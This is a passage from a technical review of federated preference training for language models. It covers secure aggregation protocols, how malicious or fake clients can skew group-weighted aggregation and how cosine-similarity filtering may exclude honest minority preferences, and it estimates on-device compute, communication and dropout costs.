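*EBS-CFL* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that hides each client's update and group from the server. Each client tests every group's model and chooses the best one, much as in FedBiscuit, but encodes its choice together with its update, so the server can decode only the combined update for each group. With four groups instead of one, each client sends roughly four times as much data and does roughly 16 times as much computing for the encoding. The protocol also needs a small, clean public dataset and a separate centre to issue keys. The server could still give every group equal weight, as FedGD does, but it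 could not choose clients evenly across groups because it cannot see which group each client belongs to.

This makes plain FedAvg followed by local adaptation more attractive. Kim and colleagues found that it can match FedGD on the synthetic data after enough adaptation. It also doesn't use groups, so the server would only need the sum of the clients' updates.

### Dishonest clients and unusual ones

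A client can damage a shared model by sending false updates, deliberately or because of a fault. Users might also exaggerate their preferences to pull the model their way, the problem Park and colleagues studied. *CQSA* (2026) points out that secure aggregation makes such clients harder to detect, because the server can no longer inspect individual updates.

A common defence discards updates that point in an unusual direction. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the server uses public data to compute a reference update for each group. It scales all client updates to the same length, so no client gains influence by sending a very large one. It then weights each update by its cosine similarity to the reference, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one, and drops any update with a negative similarity.

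This could exclude honest users with opposite tastes. In the two-parameter toy model, Anna's update is 0.19 for detecting detail and 0.88 for preferring it, while Ben's is 0.19 and −0.88, so the cosine similarity between them is −0.91. If the reference resembles Anna's update, the server drops Ben's. The shared model then keeps Anna's preference at full strength. The two preferences no longer cancel, which is what made the model easy to adapt to either user. Using one reference per group helps only if some group's reference already reflects Ben's preference.

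The server could not solve this by examining the updates more closely, because a malicious client that reversed every label on Anna's pairs would send exactly the update that Ben sends honestly. The server would need other evidence, such as proof that each client is a real user, which a fake client would find harder to supply.

Protecting small groups can also help attackers. Suppose 40 honest clients form four groups and two fake clients form a fifth. Under plain FedAvg with equal amounts of data, the fake clients have about 5% of the influence. FedGD weights every group equally, so they would have 20%, the same as a real minority of two.

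### Computing, communication and dropouts

Koo and colleagues found that, with Qwen-2 0.5B, FedVPA-GP adds 0.9 million parameters, or 0.18% of the model, and a round takes 1.18 times as long as with federated DPO. These additions are small compared with the computation and memory needed to train a language model on the client at all. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 0.5 billion parameters takes up about 1 gigabyte and one with 2 billion about 4, before counting the extra memory needed for training.

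The experiments simulated clients on powerful graphics cards and did not measure training on phones, but the time it would take can be roughly estimated. Training an adapter takes about four operations per model parameter for each token. If a preference pair has 500 tokens and a phone can sustain a trillion operations per second, the 0.5-billion-parameter model needs about one second per pair. One client's share of a FedGD round, 480 pairs, would take eight minutes. With 40 clients, each would take part in about 50 of the 400 rounds, which would take six to seven hours in total. A phone could spread this over many nights on its charger, but the time would grow in proportion to the model's size.

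Federated training also requires clients to transfer a lot of data. Franklin counted 9 megabytes for an adapter on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. At that size, each client would upload 450 megabytes over 50 rounds, or up to twice that with secure aggregation. FedGD's sorting would add about 360 megabytes of downloads per client, because each client tests four experts at a time, about ten times. The February version of MoR requires far more data. With three clients whose reward models differ in architecture, each client downloads the full set of models, which has about 5.5 billion parameters, or 11 gigabytes.

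Dropouts could undo some of the benefit of choosing clients evenly across groups. If each round selects one client from each of four groups and a fifth from any group, and a third of clients drop out at random, all four groups would be represented in only about a quarter of the rounds. In practice, dropouts may not be random, because people with old phones or poor connections might miss more rounds, and their preferences would then count for less. Selecting more clients from each group would help, if enough are online.

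Google's phone keyboard, the best-known use of federated learning, operates under quite different conditions. In Google's production system, described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), secure aggregation is optional and takes four exchanges between the server and the phones. Part of the work grows with the square of the number of users, which limits each secure sum to hundreds of them. For larger rounds, the system forms several such sums and adds them together without further protection.

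Even one of those sums covers far more people than a round in the preference experiments, which mostly involve five or ten clients drawn from a few dozen, or at most 200. Secure aggregation and noise would both be more useful at the larger scale. But a keyboard's next-word predictor is much smaller than a language model with half a billion parameters, and people supply its training labels just by typing, whereas a reward model needs users to stop and compare answers.
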